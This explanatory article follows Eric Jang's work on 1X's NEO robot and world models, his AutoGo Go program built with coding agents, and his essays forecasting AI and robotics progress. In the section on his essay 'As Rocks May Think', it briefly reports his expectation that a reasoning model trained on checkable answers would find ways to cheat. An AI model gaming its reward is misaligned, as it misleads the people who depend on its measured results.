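1X calculated that a world model that is right 70% of the time can pick the better of two policies 90% of the time if their true success rates differ by 15 percentage points. This works because random errors average out over many attempts. If the model is wrong equally often about successes and failures, a true gap of 15 points shrinks to 6 in its predictions, and roughly 230 predicted attempts per policy would be enough to pick the better one 90% of the time.

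But the team also found systematic errors, which don't average out. When trained on too few examples of failure, the model overpredicted success and generated videos in which objects shifted into easier positions. Failures staged by operators were too obvious to help, so the team needed recordings of policies failing on their own. The model also performed poorly with objects that weren't in its training data. That matters a great deal for 1X, because an unfamiliar home is full of them.

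The predictions were still useful for comparing designs. For example, they favoured a larger image network, and tests on a real robot gave the same result. *WorldGym* independently supports the approach, reporting a strong correlation between success rates inside a world model and on real robots. The 1X report credits Daniel Ho, Jack Monas, Juntao Ren and Christina Yu. Jang led the department they worked in, but he isn't among the named contributors.

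### Redwood

The policy that 1X planned to put into homes was Redwood, a vision-language-action model (VLA) for NEO and EVE. 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) reports that the model had 160 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which made it small enough to run on NEO's own computer about five times a second. NEO could therefore work without a good internet connection, though spoken commands still went through a language model off the robot. That model interpreted the request, and a second network turned it into a list of numbers for Redwood, much as in BC-Z.

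Most robots have one system for walking and another for using their hands. Redwood controlled both walking and hand movements, so NEO could lean into a heavy door or brace a hand against a wall. Redwood's training data came from 1X's offices and employees' homes. The model learned to predict NEO's movements and also where the robot's hands and the relevant objects were in the image. Failed attempts were useful for learning these positions, even though the robot shouldn't copy the movements in them.

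1X credited the main Redwood announcement to "AI Team". Jang signed a companion post on mobility, *Redwood AI* (2025), which covered a controller trained by reinforcement learning to make NEO walk, sit and kneel. He told The Robot Report that Redwood was one of the first systems of its kind for two-legged humanoids. 1X's announcement included examples of NEO grasping unfamiliar bottles, but no success rates.

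### From predicted video to movement

In March 2024 Jang argued that because a company can afford to train its largest model only once, that model should learn to generate all of the data, as a video generator does. He thought a model trained only to predict a robot's actions might be a poor starting point for later tasks. 1X's next system followed his approach.

1X (2026) announced a new version on 12 January 2026, also called "1X World Model". The 2025 version took a policy's movements and predicted the result. The new version served as the policy itself. It took an instruction, generated a video of NEO carrying it out, and derived the movements from the video.

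The video generator has 14 billion parameters, almost ninety times as many as Redwood. 1X started with a model trained on web video, trained it further on 900 hours of first-person video recorded by people, and finished with 70 hours of robot data so that it would generate NEO's body instead of a human one. A language model added detail to the short captions, which made the generated videos follow instructions better.

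A separate network, the inverse dynamics model, then turns the video into motor commands. It compares two frames a short interval apart and estimates which movements would take the robot from the first to the second. It learned this from 400 hours of recordings of NEO. Many of them show aimless motion, because the model only has to learn how movements change the picture. The software averages several estimates to make the result smoother.

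Generating five seconds of video took 11 seconds, and extracting the movements took one more. NEO then carried out the whole plan without revising it, which made it hard to react if something slipped. BC-Z's robots, by comparison, had taken a new picture ten times a second. The video generator also made errors in depth, so NEO sometimes reached too far or not far enough even when the video looked right.

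1X tested NEO on eight tasks, with 30 attempts each, and published most of the results as bar charts without exact figures. NEO never managed to draw a smiley face or pour cereal. It sometimes succeeded at ironing a shirt and opening a sliding door, even though more than 98% of the robot data used to adapt the video generator showed picking things up and putting them down. In a separate test, NEO pulled a tissue from a box 30% of the time, and 45% of the time when the system generated eight videos and used the best one. If that test also had 30 attempts per condition, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

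In its press release (2026), 1X made the much bolder claim that NEO could "turn any request into an AI capability on demand". Dar Sleeper, the vice president of growth, told the podcast Modern CTO that the team had gone to a shop, bought everything they could imagine a robot playing with, and filmed for a very long time. That is a fair way to find new objects, but the clips can't show how often NEO succeeds. The basic idea has better support from Pai, Achenbach and colleagues, who found that their own video-based policy needed about a tenth as much robot data as a comparable VLA.

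Jang later called video models the main bet "we" had made at 1X after his earlier bet on imitation learning. The release quoted Børnich and Ho, and 1X again credited the technical post to the AI team. Jang had argued for this direction and built the group that pursued it, but little public evidence shows how much of the system he designed himself.

### Doubts about home robots and teleoperation

When he left 1X, Jang recalled that most researchers and investors in 2022 had doubted that humanoids made sense. They asked why a robot needed legs, why 1X wanted to start with homes instead of factories, and where the data would come from.

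Jang argued that the human shape is the only one that works if the world is to be designed around people and not machines. In 2024, he compared three market strategies. A company that sells only a robot "brain" depends on hardware makers and customers who may not want to share their data. A company that starts with a narrow product, such as a robot lawnmower, earns money sooner but tends to stay in its niche. 1X had chosen general-purpose robots from the start, which Jang admitted nobody had made work. Børnich argued for homes over factories because homes are more varied, so robots learn more in them. Figure, a competitor, chose to begin with business customers.

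Teleoperation was the harder objection. The Robot Report noted that a person was controlling NEO when it appeared at a large Nvidia event in 2025. 1X opened orders that October at $20,000, or $499 a month, for delivery in 2026. According to Sacra's *1X Technologies*, vetted remote operators would do much of the work at first. In *Inside the Plans for 1X's Neo Robot*, Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* pressed Børnich on this, including whether NEO could unload a dishwasher by itself. The Polish journalist Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported privacy worries about operators controlling a robot inside people's homes.

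1X answered that operators' help was temporary, because experience in homes would make NEO more autonomous. It presented the January 2026 world model as a way for NEO to collect its own training data. But the model had success rates of zero on some tasks and 30% on another, so it was not ready to replace operators. Jang acknowledged that 1X was "still early in our mission" but remained confident that home robots would soon be as common as air conditioners. He has since stopped believing that they would need millions of hours of teleoperated data from customers' homes.

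### *AI is Good for You*

Outside his job, Jang advised Tortus, which makes software for doctors' paperwork, and finished *AI is Good for You*, a book he had begun in 2019 and that came out in 2023. He wrote it for general readers, without equations or code, and described it as partly a ten-year plan for his own career. The middle part sets out six ingredients for building AGI, including artificial life, learning with a person in the loop, and "just ask for generalization".

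In the introduction he disagreed with both "Doomers", who think AI will end humanity, and researchers who think AGI is far away. He believed that all the ingredients were within reach and that people could build AGI "within the decade", much sooner than the twenty years he had given himself in 2022. His definition of AGI was unusually demanding, since it required a machine with the "aliveness" and emotional capability of a person as well as the intelligence.

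Jang accepted that AGI would bring risks and struggles for power, but was "fairly confident" that it would give everyone modern comforts if people built it properly. The introduction gives more space to the benefits than to how anyone would ensure that, and leaves job losses and killer robots for the last part. He thought the media exaggerated the dangers to attract attention. In a January 2024 interview with The Gradient, he said the aim was to create ten times as much labour, not to replace workers with robots (closing remarks transcribed in New Savanna's *Eric Jang*, 2024). That leaves open what happens to people whose work a robot can do more cheaply. Jang and his interviewer, Daniel Bashir, also discussed military AI and how technology could magnify harm.

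He regarded home robots as a stepping stone to AGI, not a direct route. By March 2024 he expected AGI in software and in robots to arrive at about the same time, because both fields faced the same engineering problems, such as handling huge amounts of data and knowing when a model was likely to be wrong.

### Leaving 1X

By January 2026, 1X had hundreds of employees and had moved its main teams to the Bay Area. Jang announced his departure that month, after the new world model came out. He called leaving a hard decision and did not criticize the company. He said he was leaving because several "magical objects", his term for methods that generalize far better than expected, had appeared at once and opened up new possibilities in robotics and beyond. He wanted a few months to catch up on the field before choosing what to do next, instead of the two weeks he had taken in 2022.

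1X opened a factory in Hayward, California, that spring, with capacity for 10,000 NEOs in its first year and a target of 100,000 a year by 2027. When Mossalgue (2026) reported on the factory in May, in *Meta buys a humanoid brain*, 1X had not yet shipped any NEOs to customers. In July the company showed new hands with a sense of touch, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, thought NEO still needed reliable autonomy for everyday chores. In October TIME put NEO on its list of the year's best inventions, in *1X Neo* (2026). That month the Russian magazine Компьютерра reported, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), that NEO was on sale but that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it.

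## Independent work since leaving 1X, 2026

Jang has not announced a new job, company or investment since he left 1X. He was on sabbatical in May 2026. In August the CV on his website still ended with 1X, and on 1 December the newest entry on his blog was an essay from September in which he mentions no new role.

In his farewell post, Jang wrote that he was re-implementing deep-learning papers, working on a big tutorial and planning to visit robot companies in China in March. The first two plans became AutoGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Jang built it largely by instructing coding agents, language models that write and run code by themselves. He published the tutorial in April and taught the method on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in May. The only sign of a business is an invitation in the project's code repository to get in touch about buying training environments or data for game-playing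 research.

### How AutoGo chooses a move

Jang told Patel that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was one of the things that got him into the field. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board wins. There are 361 possible first moves, and a game played to the end can last 300 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. AlphaGo used neural networks to avoid checking most of them. Jang had never understood how a network of about ten layers could replace such a deep search, and he wanted to know how cheaply one person could now build a strong Go program.

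AutoGo's network estimates two things from a board position. One is the chance of winning from that position, which lets the program evaluate a line of play without playing it to the end. The other is the policy, a probability for each possible move, which lets the program skip most moves.

The search builds a tree of possible continuations. On each pass, the program follows the most promising moves through the tree until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. It adds that position to the tree, asks the network who is winning, and uses the answer to update the average for every move on the path. At each step down the tree it takes the move with the highest score:

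$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

$Q$ is the average result the search has found for the move so far, $P$ is the network's probability for it, and $n$ is the number of times the search has tried it. $N$ is the total number of tries from that position, and the constant $c$ sets how much the program explores. Suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has made 16 tries, divided among three moves:

| Move | Q | P | n | Exploration bonus | Score |
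|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The program searches the third move next, even though its results have been the worst, because the network rates it highly and the search has tried it only four times. If the new result leaves the move's average at 0.40, the move's score drops to about 0.74, and the program searches the second move next.

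During training, a program like this makes between 200 and about 2,000 passes per move. It then plays a move that the search visited often, discards the tree and starts again on its next turn, but it keeps the visit counts for training. If the search above had stopped after 16 passes, the counts of 10, 2 and 4 would become probabilities of 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%. The network had given 30%, 20% and 50%, so training would move its probabilities towards those from the search. The next search then starts from better probabilities and can improve on them again. The network also learns to predict who won each game.

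Jang contrasted this with rewarding every move in the games a program wins. If two equally good versions of the program play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 because of a single clever move, rewarding the winner's moves reinforces that move along with thousands of others that made no difference. The search supplies a better target for every position, including those in lost games. Jang compared this to DAgger, the method of learning from human corrections he had used in BC-Z, with the search replacing the person.

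The method depends on the network's estimates of who is winning. If the programs always resign early, the training data no longer includes finished games, the network loses its ability to judge them, and the search can then make the policy worse. Jang suggested banning resignation in about 10% of games. The method is also hard to transfer to language models, because the exploration bonus relies on trying the same move repeatedly, and a language model almost never produces the same line of thought twice. He thought another form of lookahead might still work for them.

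### Cost and playing strength

Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power, donated about $10,000 of it. Jang spent around $4,000 on exploratory work and $3,000 on the final training run. His tutorial compares the computing time with that of earlier programs:

| Program | Year | Processor hours | Learned from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | 2016 | 40,000 | No |
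| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 464,000 | Yes |
| KataGo | 2020 | 12,000 | Yes |
| AutoGo | 2026 | 3,000 (preliminary) | No |

KataGo is a strong open-source Go program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street. AutoGo's total is less impressive than it looks, because Jang trained his network to beat KataGo, while Wu had no such opponent to learn from. A 2026 processor also does far more work in an hour than an older one. Jang acknowledged that catching up always takes fewer resources than being first. In May he was still checking whether his program could learn from scratch.

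According to the tutorial, AutoGo won 80 of 104 games against a KataGo network in April, or 77%. The margin of error for that many games is about eight percentage points, so AutoGo was clearly the stronger player in this match. But a program trained to beat one opponent may have learned that opponent's weaknesses, so the result doesn't show how AutoGo would do against others.

A few weeks later, Jang was more modest in *AutoGo*, the description that accompanies the code, writing that his best model "plays OK" but misjudges which groups of stones are alive. He blamed the scoring rules used in training. At the end of a game, human players agree on which stones are doomed and remove them. The Tromp-Taylor rules, which most Go programs train on because a computer can apply them without judgement, count every stone still on the board. A network trained on these rules can treat a hopeless group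 as points. The public version of AutoGo now removes dead stones before counting the score. It also describes the network as trained from self-play, so Jang may have replaced the version he discussed with Patel.

Jang had hoped that faster chips and a simpler recipe would make KataGo's many special techniques unnecessary. He tentatively concluded that some of them no longer matter much, especially for a network that starts by training against a strong opponent. Training first on a small 9-by-9 board still saved a lot of time. He had not managed to build a strong program from scaling laws alone, which predict how performance improves with more computing power. This was partly because he had started measuring them while his code still had bugs, which gave him bad data.

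### What the coding agents could and couldn't do

Jang cared more about automating the research than about Go. By late December 2025, before he announced that he was leaving 1X, he had started using Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. He mostly used the Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 models.

Jang wrote a standard command for experiments. The agent creates a folder, writes and runs a program to answer Jang's question, saves the data and charts, and reports the findings and what is still unknown. He once asked for ten experiments in a row to improve the accuracy of a small Go network, each with the same limit on computing power. The agent had to decide what to change after each result. Jang left such jobs running overnight and read the reports in the morning.

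Older tuning software, such as Google's Vizier, searches through settings that a researcher has listed. Jang's agents could also rewrite the program. An agent might detect that one layer was barely learning and redesign it, or invent a new way to vary the training data. Jang found the agents very good at this kind of work and at running almost any experiment he could describe.

The agents were much worse at deciding which experiments were worth doing. When a line of work wasn't making progress, they didn't look for the underlying obstacle. Jang often had to suspect a bug himself and ask about it, and Claude could then find the cause. He thought stronger models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, might not have this weakness. His findings describe the models of spring 2026 and come from his own work on one project, without a comparison to people doing the same work.

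Jang also suggested using Go to train agents in research judgement. An agent could propose a change, predict how much it would improve the program, and then test the prediction by playing games, which are quick to run and hard to fake. Patel doubted that this would capture the most important discoveries. He pointed out that in 2015 no automatic test could have distinguished the first paper on scaling laws from any other paper with a chart. Jang replied that DeepMind's researchers had started with games and presumably learned things that later helped them build language models, so automated researchers might benefit too. Patel countered that people had also blamed Google's early lag in language models on its attachment to older methods. Jang admitted that his argument wasn't rigorous. Winning more games would be a good check that an agent hadn't fooled itself, but it wouldn't teach the agent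 which questions matter outside Go.

### *As Rocks May Think*

In February, Jang published the essay *As Rocks May Think*, whose title refers to Vannevar Bush's 1945 article "As We May Think". He argued that machines can now reason well enough to carry out research, and that this will create an enormous demand for computing power.

Most of the essay is a history of attempts to make machines reason. Early systems applied strict logical rules to a store of facts, but one false fact could invalidate a whole chain of conclusions. Jang's example is the rule that all mammals have kidneys, which fails for a horse that has lost one. Systems that calculated with probabilities could handle exceptions, but the calculations grew too large, and small uncertainties accumulated until no conclusion was reliable. AlphaGo combined the two approaches, using exact rules to generate moves and a neural network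 to evaluate them, which was possible only because Go has fixed rules.

Language models are more flexible. In 2022, researchers found that asking a model to work step by step improved its answers, and many looked for better prompts. Jang described this as "prospecting for lucky circuits", because a prompt can only bring out abilities that training has already produced. In his account, the larger advance was to train reasoning directly. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a strong language model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to problems that software could check, such as mathematics and coding tests. It didn't grade the reasoning that led to those answers.

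Jang had expected a model trained like this to find ways to cheat. As an outsider, he guessed that earlier attempts had failed mainly because the models were too weak to produce good reasoning that training could reward. He concluded that a method that fails with a weak starting model may work with a strong one. This updates his 2021 slogan, "just ask for generalization", since asking is enough only once the model has the ability, and it sometimes needs further training to gain it.

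Jang then predicted in the essay that cheap reasoning would leave researchers who still run their experiments one at a time behind those with several agents working in parallel. Companies would run models around the clock to reason about deadlines and old code, and armies would use them to play out war games. He compared the effect to that of air conditioning, which made it possible to work through the day in hot countries. By his figures, air conditioning uses about 10% of the world's electricity, while computing in data centres uses less than 1%. He based his forecast of demand partly on his own computing use, which is weak evidence about everyone else's because few people have a reason to run AI experiments all night.

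He also wrote that *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, two well-known forecasts in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply within a few years, now seemed plausible "if not likely". He said he was being "intentionally over-exuberant" to draw attention to the speed of progress. In the essay, he called coding agents "automated scientists", but by May he was describing them as closer to tireless research assistants who still needed a supervisor. On that account, the faster scenarios depend on how soon models learn to choose their own research questions.

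### *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*

In September Jang was similarly optimistic about robots. He borrowed the phrase "smooth exponential" from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who uses it for the steady growth of AI capabilities. Individual research projects stall and jump, but Jang argued that these ups and downs cancel out when enough people work on a problem, much as a gas behaves predictably although its molecules don't. He believed robotics had just entered a period of steady growth and might repeat the rise of language models within 12 to 24 months.

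The first of his three reasons was the number of people now working on robots, especially in China, where several strong companies are pursuing each combination of robot body, training data and market. Cheap parts and openly released vision-language-action models also let newcomers start further ahead.

The second was that general language models such as GPT-6 Astra could now control robots. Jang cited Robocurve, a company that tests these models on manipulation. Millions of people use the same models for other things, so outsiders can check the models' abilities. He expected robotics to adopt the public rankings and forecasting methods used in language-model research.

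The third was data, and here he had changed his mind. He used to think that home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperated recordings from customers' homes, much as Tesla had collected driving data from its customers' cars. He now thought that a robot could get its general knowledge from other sources and needed only a little data from its own body to learn control. The first successes used recordings from other robots. Later ones used hand-held grippers with cameras, and then video filmed from a person's own viewpoint. Jang estimated what a leading company trained on in 2026:

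| Kind of data | Rough amount |
|---|---|
| Video from a person's viewpoint | Millions of hours |
| Recordings from hand-held grippers | Hundreds of thousands of hours |
| Teleoperated robots of various kinds | Tens of thousands of hours |
| High-quality demonstrations on the robot itself | A few hours |

Only the last row is tied to a particular robot, so any company could use most of the collection. 1X trained its January 2026 world model on far more human video than robot data, which follows the same pattern on a much smaller scale.

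If Jang is right, 1X's plan to improve NEO with experience from customers' homes gives it less of an advantage than he once thought, because competitors can get most of what they need without customers. He similarly advised investors to bet on the growth of the whole field instead of trying to pick one winner. His examples were Nvidia, which sells chips to everyone in AI, and Unitree, whose humanoids many researchers use.

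### Home robots by October 2027

In a talk in April, Jang predicted that the first two or three general-purpose home robots would go on the market in October 2027, and that a dozen or more companies in China and the United States would soon follow. He thought the first models might do little more than put things away, fold laundry and do a few party tricks, and would sell to a few thousand enthusiasts. He expected factories and other businesses to buy in much larger numbers once the robots became "very useful".

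Spirit AI already reports results close to that first stage, with a 90% success rate on simple tasks in structured living rooms, according to International Business Times' *Humanoid Robots Are Closing In on Their 'ChatGPT Moment,' Chinese Startup Says* (2026). That rate might satisfy an enthusiast, but a household that asked for ten tasks a day would see about one failure a day, and ordinary living rooms are less orderly. NEO, the robot Jang knows best, still relied on a remote operator in October 2026.

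The data argument is convincing for teaching a robot what to do, but less so for the last part of a movement, where both BC-Z and 1X's video-based model had trouble. Video of a person's hands doesn't record how hard the fingers press, so more video may not fix such errors. The few hours of demonstrations at the bottom of Jang's table would have to fix them, and he described those as enough for "high-performance demos", which is a lower standard than working in an unfamiliar kitchen.

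Speed is another problem for language models. In *Ultra Instinct*, an essay from July 2025, Jang estimated that they took about half a second to begin a reply, which allows one or two decisions a second. People decide where to look and where to put their hands about ten times a second. A slow model can pick up a stationary cup but is likely to react too late if the cup slips. Newer models may be faster, and a language model can leave quick movements to a smaller network. The September essay calls the models' robot skills competent but gives no success rates or reaction times.

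Jang hasn't yet shown that progress in robotics is smooth. In May he told Patel that large robotics models, when plotted by the computing power used to train them, were "all over the place", with no clean line like the one for language models. He attributed this to robotics teams trying to get particular abilities working, with little reason to use computing power efficiently. In September he suggested that a shared dataset would let researchers measure progress without robots, by testing how accurately a model predicts recorded movements. But 1X had found this kind of measure a poor guide to real performance, so a smooth curve on that test might be little help in predicting whether a robot can clear a table.

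The forecast will also be hard to judge. Jang had written in February that people could already pre-order a "general purpose home humanoid". In the forecast, he presumably means a robot that does chores without a remote operator, but he didn't say how often it would have to succeed or how much human help would disqualify it.
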